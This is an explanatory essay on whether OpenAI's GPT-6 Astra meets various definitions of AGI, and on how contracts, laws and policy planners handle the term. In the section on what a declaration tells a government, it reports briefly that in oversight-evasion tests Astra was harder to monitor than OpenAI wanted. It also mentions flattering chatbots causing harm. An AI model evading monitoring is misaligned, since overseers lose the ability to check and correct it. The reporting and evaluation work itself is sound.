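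A more careful case appeared in *Nature* seven months before Astra. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) argued that generally intelligent machines already existed "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Chen, Belkin and their two colleagues were not launching a product, and they work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics.

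Chen and colleagues propose judging machines' intelligence the way people judge one another's, by accumulating evidence rather than by a single decisive test. They divide the evidence into three tiers. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the first as basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to it. The second requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is unnecessary for general intelligence because hardly any people reach it either.

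This is a fair way to refute the claim that machines have no general intelligence at all. It is weaker evidence that they match people in every area, because the second tier is based mostly on impressive successes. Under Shane Legg's definition of minimal AGI, a system that misreads a clock would not qualify even if it had won a mathematics medal.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google sets the date even earlier. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI came with language models. The first large ones were barely articulate, but they were general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at arithmetic. He argues that predicting the next word in a text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it acquires an open-ended range of other abilities. In people, language is a separate faculty, and someone who loses it through brain damage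 may still play chess or compose music. He thinks language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet first. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would still reason better. This standard excludes people as well as Astra, because it requires a more efficient learner than any human. Ben Goertzel's objection is more practical. He has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though it does them faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first complaint wouldn't rule Astra out under Legg's definition, since a system that matched an AI researcher at everything would be well above a typical person.

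The best-known denial came from Gary Marcus. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports that within hours of Huang's post, Marcus replied that it contained "no evidence and no definitions". But he had called the model itself a likely "genuine advance" in an early reaction that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum thread.

The consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of changing his standard for AGI. Marcus helped write the ten-domain definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but he answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. According to the bet, completing eight of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but Forrester thinks several of them describe superintelligence. The complaint about consistency is fair, though it doesn't help Huang much, because he hadn't shown that Astra met the earlier definition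 either.

### Why Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

The most discussed evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of François Chollet's puzzles. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public who were not selected for puzzle skill, and reports that people can solve every game.

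On launch day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%, each obtained with a different harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out the moves it chooses. Because a game takes many requests to the model, the harness also determines what information from earlier turns the model can still use.

Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote from one request to the next, like someone who plays an unfamiliar game over several days and forgets everything overnight except what is on a page of notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed the conversation when it grew long.

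OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retained reasoning and compression tripled the model's score. With both settings on, it solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. Under the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, it never scored below 96.7%, even at the "none" setting. Astra could evidently work the games out, so this is good evidence that its difficulty was keeping track of what it had learned.

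The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the adapter's role. The adapter contains no solutions to the games, and the reasoning it preserves is Astra's own. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that intelligence tests can err in both directions. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was reading people's body language, while other test-takers seem unintelligent only because the procedure is unfamiliar to them. The Standard harness may underrate a model that was built to keep its reasoning. Still, it gives the model all the information it needs, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The Standard harness is also the fairer way to compare models from different companies.

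On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. On average, it used about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games. It reports that people are still more efficient than programs that rely on brute force, but that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game's rules. Astra was expensive to run, however. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

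ARC Prize nevertheless does not call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover a small part of that. Their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same result, and each game has a definite goal, none of which is true of a nurse's work on a busy ward. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it was not changing the standard after Astra had met it.

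### Astra and the definitions

A week after the launch, a society of AGI researchers assessed Astra against the tests proposed since Alan Turing's in 1950. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), found that there was no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities researchers consider important. The only Turing test results it could cite were from earlier GPT models.

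The table applies the definitions from the previous section, along with those of Chen and colleagues and ARC Prize, to the public evidence as of early October 2026.

| Definition of AGI | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: broad ability through language | Yes, as did models in 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues: the first two tiers of evidence | Yes, as did earlier models, in their view |
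| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | Yes, as did ChatGPT in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Plausibly, but nobody has shown it |
| Legg: minimal AGI | Cannot be judged |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | Probably not |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| METR: nearly all non-physical work, including projects of several months | Not shown |
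| Transformative AI | No |

Competent AGI is the highest level that Astra can reasonably be said to have reached, because it requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks rather than all of them. Forrester's verdict of "just barely competent" would fit, but nobody can confirm it without a standard set of tasks.

The available scores don't show how a skilled adult would do on the same tasks, which is the comparison the level depends on. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results fit the familiar pattern of uneven capability. According to The Next Web, OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

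No one has published the results of Legg's test for minimal AGI. The search for failures would take months, and Astra had been out for only one month. A negative result could come much sooner, since one confirmed failure is enough to fail the test.

Whether Astra meets the Hendrycks definition depends on what counts as memory. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a single zero rules out AGI. Brockman argues that it doesn't matter whether a system keeps its memories in the network or in a file of notes, as long as it can learn and adapt. He told Stratechery that writing things down had gone further than was "almost reasonable". Hendrycks and colleagues would call the notes a workaround for a missing ability. Astra doesn't meet their definition, however well it does in the other nine domains, unless evaluators accept the notes as memory or Astra has a new form of memory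 that OpenAI hasn't described.

OpenAI's president ought to care most about the economic definition in the company's charter, which requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra has laid out a circuit board, formatted a contract and drafted a tax return, all tasks OpenAI chose to demonstrate. Axios notes that it remains to be seen whether Astra can do such work in real workplaces without critical errors. These few examples are far from showing that it meets the charter's standard. Fortune describes the definition as covering "all" economically valuable work, but the charter's word is "most". Astra would fail Fortune's version because "all" includes physical work such as plumbing.

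Transformative AI is the easiest case. Astra has not changed society as much as the industrial revolution did, and it could hardly have done so in a month. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the market's indifference to Huang's announcement, which suggests that investors don't think the announcement brought such a change closer. But they may already have expected progress like Astra's.

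It also matters which system did what, because people who speak of "AI" as a whole can easily credit one system with the strengths of several. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and verify it. AGI Society treats the proof, which still needs independent scrutiny, as evidence of what OpenAI is developing, not of what Astra can do.

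### Two days of work and projects that last months

METR's definition requires AI to complete projects that take months, and METR also produces the best-known measurement of how long a task AI can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates a "time horizon" for each model from its performance on more than a hundred software tasks. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs to complete it. If a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take an expert four hours, its 50% time horizon is four hours, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

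The longest horizon METR had listed by the summer of 2026 was "at least 16 hours", for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen hours is two working days, while a three-month project takes one person about 520 hours, more than 30 times as long.

Succeeding half the time is also not good enough for most employers. Suppose a two-week project consists of five two-day pieces, and an agent has an even chance of getting each piece right. If it could not notice and fix its mistakes, it would complete the whole project about 3% of the time. Real agents can check their work and try again, so they should do better, but a two-day horizon is weak evidence about what would happen over months. METR's tasks are also all software tasks, so they don't test work like running a legal case, where an opponent is trying to make the plan fail.

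The words "at least" are important because the real figure could be much higher. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long and hard enough to find the limits of the best models. In a separate post, METR (2026) explains that its results depend more on the choice of statistical method as models master the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. So the figure doesn't show whether the newest models can run months-long projects.

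METR published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider it robust. By early October, METR had published none for Astra. Anyone who says that Astra meets METR's definition, or that it clearly doesn't, is going beyond METR's measurements.

### What a declaration tells a government

A government can learn from an announcement like Brockman's that someone with early access to a powerful model thinks it has passed an important threshold. That is worth following up, because developers see their models before anyone else does, but they also have reasons to exaggerate. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that Astra arrived ahead of a planned stock-market listing.

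Officials would need to ask which definition the company is using, which model it means, who ran the tests and under what conditions. The conditions matter because Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under one set and 62.7% under another. A minister who heard only one of those scores would have a very different idea of the product from a minister who heard only the other.

Even a well-supported declaration that AGI has arrived would concern only capability, the first of RAND's three stages. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations. A finance ministry could not learn from the announcement how many employers would use Astra, what it would cost them, or how many people would lose work.

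OpenAI disclosed two other findings about Astra that a security agency would need to respond to even if the model met none of the definitions in the table. Astra was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. According to Axios, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also acknowledged that, in tests of whether Astra could evade oversight, the model was harder to monitor than the company would like.

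Calling the model AGI gave governments no new powers over it either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the US government's pre-launch review was voluntary and expressly not a form of approval. The European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market, whether or not its maker calls it AGI.

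## What happens when a contract or a law has to define AGI?

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied it with computing power in return for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft would have no right to sell anything that counted as AGI. For almost seven years, the commercial rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on a term that researchers couldn't agree on.

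### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That is almost the wording of OpenAI's charter, and it has the same ambiguities. But OpenAI's public announcement of the deal described a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person could, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that did bookkeeping, customer service and routine programming better than people might satisfy the contract while falling far short of the announcement.

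Who would apply the definition mattered just as much. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide ‘when we’ve attained AGI’*, OpenAI's position was that the six members of its nonprofit board would determine when it had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system the board judged to be AGI. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's most valuable rights on its own, using a definition loose enough to support several answers.

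In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had set a financial test for AGI in an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, quoted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the older wording, so a system would also have to outperform people at most valuable work.

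The profit test is a poor definition of intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product that does one thing, while competition could keep the price of a far more capable system too low to earn that much. The test makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI had capped what its early backers could earn, and the test meant they would not lose the technology before it could generate enough profit to pay them in full. At the time, OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, so the test probably put AGI years away regardless of what the models could do.

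Even with the $100 billion figure, OpenAI and Microsoft could have disagreed about whether a system qualified. Accountants can check what a system has earned, but the reported test was whether it had the *ability* to earn that much. OpenAI could have forecast $100 billion, while Microsoft, assuming lower prices and stronger competitors, could have forecast half as much.

The clause also gave each company something to bargain with. OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm, possibly to prepare for a stock-market listing, and needed Microsoft's approval. Microsoft withheld it to get the clause removed, according to The Information's reporting, as summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*.

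### The expert panel, and the end of the clause

The companies reached a compromise on 28 October 2025. OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Six months later they changed the terms again. The table compares the terms in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
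| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models | Only through Microsoft's Azure cloud for programming interfaces, until AGI | Through any cloud provider |

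The October agreement made the panel's decision less important, since Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products even after AGI. But a lot of money still depended on when the panel verified AGI. The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) says OpenAI's payments were 20% of its revenue. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a year, verification at the start of that year instead of the end would save it $10 billion. Microsoft would have wanted a later date, although it would have recovered part of its loss through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

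The announcement did not specify who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what evidence they would need. Outside experts are more credible than a board ruling on its own company's contract, but they can't apply a definition until someone settles what it means. If the panel had met to consider GPT-6 Astra under the 2019 contract's wording, its members would first have had to agree on what "most" and "humans" meant. Each company would have had a financial reason to prefer experts who interpreted those words in its favor.

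In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI were still saying publicly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It describes the payments as continuing "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean the clause is gone. Siegler thinks OpenAI gave up the clause so it could sell its models through Amazon's cloud. The companies haven't published the amended contract, so the end of the clause is an inference. It is a strong one for the payments, since reaching AGI can't stop payments that continue regardless of technical progress. It is less clear whether AGI still affects some smaller provision, such as the rights to research methods.

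The terms changed four months before Astra launched. If the October terms had still applied, OpenAI could have formally declared AGI and so started a process that could end its payments to Microsoft. Under the new terms, Greg Brockman's remarks about AGI at the launch had no obvious effect on what either company owed the other.

The companies had tried a written definition, a board's judgement, a sum of money and a panel of experts before settling on dates. A date is unrelated to how capable an AI system is, but neither company can dispute whether it has passed.

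### What legislators count instead

Governments have mostly avoided defining AGI. Their main laws instead identify the models and companies they regulate by a combination of general descriptions, computing power and revenue.

| Law | Who or what it covers | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI models | Significant generality and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently |
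| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier models | Training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Developed a frontier model, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
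| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | The same two figures as California |

An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A data centre with 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations and about ten days to reach the European figure, which is a tenth as large.

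The EU's description of a general-purpose model comes closest to defining AGI, since it also refers to generality and competence. But a model need not match a typical adult, let alone an expert, to meet it, and any of today's large language models easily qualifies. Because "significant generality" is still open to argument, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a numerical threshold for this category too, of more than 10²³ operations for a model that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

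Computing power has a big advantage over any measure of ability, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The developer also has to reserve chips and pay for electricity, which leaves records an inspector can check. The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold or learning that it will, but no developer could give that kind of notice about AGI.

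But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations, and a small model can learn from the answers of a large one. Changes after training can matter too. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness than with the other, although the computing power used to train it was the same. A specialised biological model could also fall well below the threshold and be more dangerous than a chatbot above it.

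Revenue is even easier to check, since large companies already have auditors. A revenue threshold also keeps the heaviest duties away from universities and start-ups that couldn't afford a compliance department. However, revenue measures the size of a business. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing on sale could train the world's most powerful model without counting as a "large frontier developer" in California. It would still have some duties there, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, which can be well below the current revenue of a fast-growing company.

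These laws include ways to correct some of the errors. In Europe, the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of the European Parliament. California asks its technology department to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass. The European arrangement is better suited to a figure that will go out of date, as the American export limit on "high-performance computers" did. But it gives officials more discretion and makes next year's rules less certain for companies.

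### Official texts that name advanced AI

Some American legislation does use the terms that these laws avoid. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, and the committee must consider AGI, among other subjects. A vague term does little harm there, because nobody breaks the law or loses a licence if the committee studies something that turns out not to be AGI.

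Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in 2025. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people across most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. That standard of performance is closer to the usual meaning of AGI than of superintelligence. The bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as California, rather than this definition to determine which developers must submit their systems for testing.

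The confusion between AI and superintelligence became official policy on 29 September 2026, when the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". President Trump said the new term better reflected what the technology could do. He also called "super" "the best word of all", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

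The order binds only the executive branch, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* explains. Agencies have to use the new name in their letters, websites and reports, but existing regulations and contracts stay as they are. An executive order can't rewrite a statute, so the legal definition of AI from 2020 still applies. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set, which includes a program that recommends films. A federal agency could now describe such a program as "super intelligence" while administering a law that calls it AI.

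The president's science and technology adviser has 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and recommend whether it should modify, expand or replace the definition of AI. The government is already using the term without having defined it, and a new definition would change the law only if Congress passed it. The adviser could treat "super intelligence" and "AI" as synonyms, which would make "super" meaningless, or reserve the new term for systems far beyond human ability, which would make much of the government's new vocabulary inaccurate.

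On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. The accord has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing.

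No published account of the accord mentions a definition of super intelligence, and the accord hardly needs one yet. Its commitments concern companies that develop and deploy frontier models, and the six that accepted them can be identified by their leaders' signatures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the White House meeting without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos.

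If the commitments became law, a list of signatures would no longer be enough to show who was covered. The accord allows for this: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." A law would apply to companies that never volunteered, and they would need to know whether it covered their models. Congress could borrow California's thresholds, and then having "super intelligence" in the title would cause little trouble. If the duties applied only to super intelligence, companies could spend years in court over whether their models qualified.

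The United States and China have a similar disagreement over names. After the two presidents met in September 2026, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be harmless while officials are only arranging to meet, and could even help by letting each government use the name it prefers at home. But it would matter if the two countries agreed to report "serious super intelligence incidents". An American official following the executive order could take the phrase to cover any AI system, while a Chinese official using the ordinary meaning could conclude there was nothing to report, because superintelligence didn't exist yet.

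### Could a law ban superintelligence?

A ban is the hardest case because anyone who might break it needs to understand it in advance. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

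That works as a political demand, and its supporters could reasonably leave the drafting to lawyers. But suppose a legislature copied the definition into a criminal statute. A company then trains a model that it expects to be a better programmer than the last one. Three weeks after training ends, its engineers connect the model to a new memory system and find that it outperforms the best human experts in every field they test. Did the company commit a crime when it started training, when it finished, or when the engineers connected the memory? Nobody there could have known at the start what the model would be able to do, and by the time they knew, the system that the law was meant to prevent already existed.

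A prosecutor would have trouble too. The definition covers "all humans" and "essentially all" tasks, so the defence could look for a negotiator or poet who was still better than the machine and argue about how many exceptions "essentially" allows. A company could also say, perhaps truthfully, that it had been aiming for something just short of superintelligence.

Defining the offence by its outcome has advantages. A developer can't get around it by using fewer chips or a cleverer training method, and it describes the danger people worry about rather than a proxy for it. Other laws also punish outcomes; a factory owner who poisons a river may be liable even if it was unintentional. But the owner can measure what the factory discharges while there is still time to stop, and a court can make the owner pay for the clean-up. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe,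 there may be no court able to impose a penalty afterwards. A company might also treat a fine as a cost of building an enormously profitable product.

A better-drafted law would define superintelligence only in its statement of purpose, and attach its prohibitions to steps a developer can recognise before taking them. For example, it could forbid unlicensed training runs above a set amount of computing power. A developer would know from its own plans whether it needed a licence. A regulator could also require a licence for a smaller run that looked dangerous, provided it told the developer before the run began. The European Commission has a similar power to designate a model below its threshold.

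The licence could then allow training to proceed in stages. At each stage, independent evaluators would test the model for listed abilities, and the developer would have to stop if the model had any of them. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete, observable triggers for reconsidering plans, and two of their examples help show which abilities to list. One is AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own. Evaluators could test this by giving a model a set of projects, although the law would have to specify how many it must complete and how much help it may have. The other, AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research, would be a worse legal test because, as with "most economically valuable work", someone would first have to decide what to count, whether hours, experiments or ideas.

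Developers should also be able to ask for a binding decision before they spend the money. The tests should use the memory, tools and other software that make the model most capable, because otherwise a company could pass with a weak set-up and then switch to a stronger one.

Such a law would delay some harmless models and miss a dangerous one that needed little computing power, mistakes that an outcome-based ban would in theory avoid. It would also depend on evaluators who can recognise an ability when a model has it, and on stages short enough that the model doesn't gain several of the listed abilities between tests.

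## Should public planning be built around AGI at all?

Legislators have mostly managed without defining AGI, and several critics think other planners should do the same. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments and businesses would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced AGI tomorrow, by whatever definition.

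### Why an announcement might change nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor think many people picture AGI as something like the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as the goal of the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt whether it had worked, and because it quickly helped to end a war and changed relations between states. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to be as easy to recognize or to have such large effects so quickly.

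So far, people have been able to doubt that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. GPT-6 Astra divided people in much the same way seventeen months later.

Narayanan and Kapoor fault the available definitions of AGI. If AGI means a humanlike mind, it depends on internal workings that researchers struggle to observe. If it means high test scores, developers will build systems that are good at tests. If it means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as in OpenAI's charter, no laboratory can test for it, because the result depends on conditions outside the system, including what people allow it to do. For example, an AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless we let it run large experiments on patients, which Narayanan and Kapoor say we shouldn't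 and won't do, however capable it becomes.

This argument is strong against waiting for an announcement but weaker against planning. Economists usually recognise a recession only months after it has begun, and they disagree about the definition, yet finance ministries can plan for recessions because monthly figures on jobs and spending start to change early. Planning for AGI would require similar figures, which none of the definitions provides.

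### What happened when factories got electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity, computing and the internet did. Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove the machines through long overhead shafts and belts. Many of the first owners to buy electric motors put one where the engine had been and changed little else. An account published by O'Reilly notes that this brought little advantage.

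The large gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of crowding them around a shaft, but this often required a new building and different training. According to one summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's longer essay setting out their view, the motors date to the 1880s and the productivity gains to the 1920s.

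An insurer that gives its claims staff a chatbot has added a tool but left the rest of its process unchanged. To gain much more, it might have to let software settle simple claims from start to finish. Even with a better model, it would then still have to connect old databases, satisfy a regulator and decide who pays when the software is wrong.

So far the economic evidence mostly fits this account. The journalist Derek Thompson observed in 2026 that, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, American growth was average and unemployment was still below 5%. Radiology is a good example because experts expected it to change early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, a position he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic has adopted more than 250 AI models since 2016, mostly in radiology, and according to Prospect it employs 55% more radiologists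 than it did then.

Critics of the slow view answer that software spreads much faster than factory machinery. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens discusses a comparison in which 40% of American adults were using generative AI within two years, while personal computers reached only 20% in three. She thinks AI should be compared not with the computer but with social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to take off.

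But many people use AI only occasionally, and a clerk who only asks a chatbot to improve an email still counts as a user. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan notes that the same 40% of adults used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are from 2024, and use has probably grown since.

Studies of AI use at work have mixed results, as Sarma and colleagues show in their RAND study. Consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks that suited the model, but substantially worse work on tasks that didn't. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. That trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed today, but better evidence that a ministry shouldn't rely on asking people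 whether AI has made them more productive.

The more serious reply is that AGI could speed up its own adoption, which no earlier technology could do. An electric motor couldn't redesign the factory, but AGI could learn an insurer's procedures as a new employee would, connect the old databases and draft the application to the regulator. That would remove much of the work that has slowed adoption. Neither the record of electrification nor productivity figures for AI without those abilities can rule this out. Some delays would remain, though. A regulator may take a year to approve even a well-written application, and staff who fear for their jobs may resist.

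Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a declaration of AGI wouldn't by itself cause mass unemployment the following month. Planning on a delay of several decades is riskier, because that estimate is based on earlier technologies, which couldn't help with their own introduction.

A slow transition could still be unlike any before it, as *AI is not normal technology* points out. In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum reads Narayanan as expecting gradual progress towards AGI, or something very like it, over the next few decades. If that reading is right, much of the dispute is about pace. A pension system funded by taxes on wages would need reform whether progress was fast or gradual, but gradual progress would give the government far longer to do it.

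### Dangers that don't wait for adoption

The history of factories is a poor guide to misuse, because a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator. That is why Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to capability, the first of their three stages. Before releasing Astra to anyone, OpenAI judged that the model had reached the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity.

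Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people confuse capability with power. They use "capability" to mean whether a system can solve a task correctly, and "power" to mean its ability to change the world, which depends on what people connect it to. For example, a bank can use a model to advise on suspicious payments without letting it move money. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses have good reasons to keep this kind of control, as they have with self-driving cars, and that regulation can add to those reasons.

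This argument is persuasive when the company that takes the risk also suffers the loss. A carmaker pays for crashes through lawsuits, recalls and lost sales. But if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, the victims would suffer nearly all of the harm. The distinction is also hard to maintain for hacking, because a system that is good at breaking into computers can reach things nobody connected it to. And a person who means harm will give a system as much power as they can.

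But security planners don't need a concept of AGI to prepare for these early dangers. The dangers show that new AI can have immediate effects, but they give a security agency more reason to watch for particular abilities than for generality.

AI that improves AI is a partial exception. If a system could do nearly all AI research, each generation might build the next one faster, and capabilities could grow quickly inside a laboratory before the rest of the economy changed. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this because research also depends on computing power, costs and experience in the real world. They admit they could be wrong and call for early warning systems. They add that the usual definitions of AGI don't cover the ability to improve AI, so either could arrive long before the other.

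Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to become more resilient and to help people adopt AI productively. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, infers from their argument that safety laws written now to prevent an AGI catastrophe would probably aim at the wrong targets. Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the record of recent predictions. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they note that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people expected from AI has not materialised.

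That record is a good reason to prefer measures that help in many situations, such as preparing hospitals to keep working when their computers fail. It is a weaker reason to delay rules for a danger that developers have already measured. A government can consider who should have access to a model that can break into well-protected networks without predicting what society will look like in 2040.

### Can the term survive uneven capability?

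Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks the term AGI was once useful but no longer is. She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like one thing from a distance but many separate points from inside. When people coined the term in the early 2000s, the AI they could build only filtered spam or read postcodes, so "AGI" pointed clearly enough to something far more capable. She thinks AI is now inside the cloud, because it meets some people's definitions and falls far short of others'.

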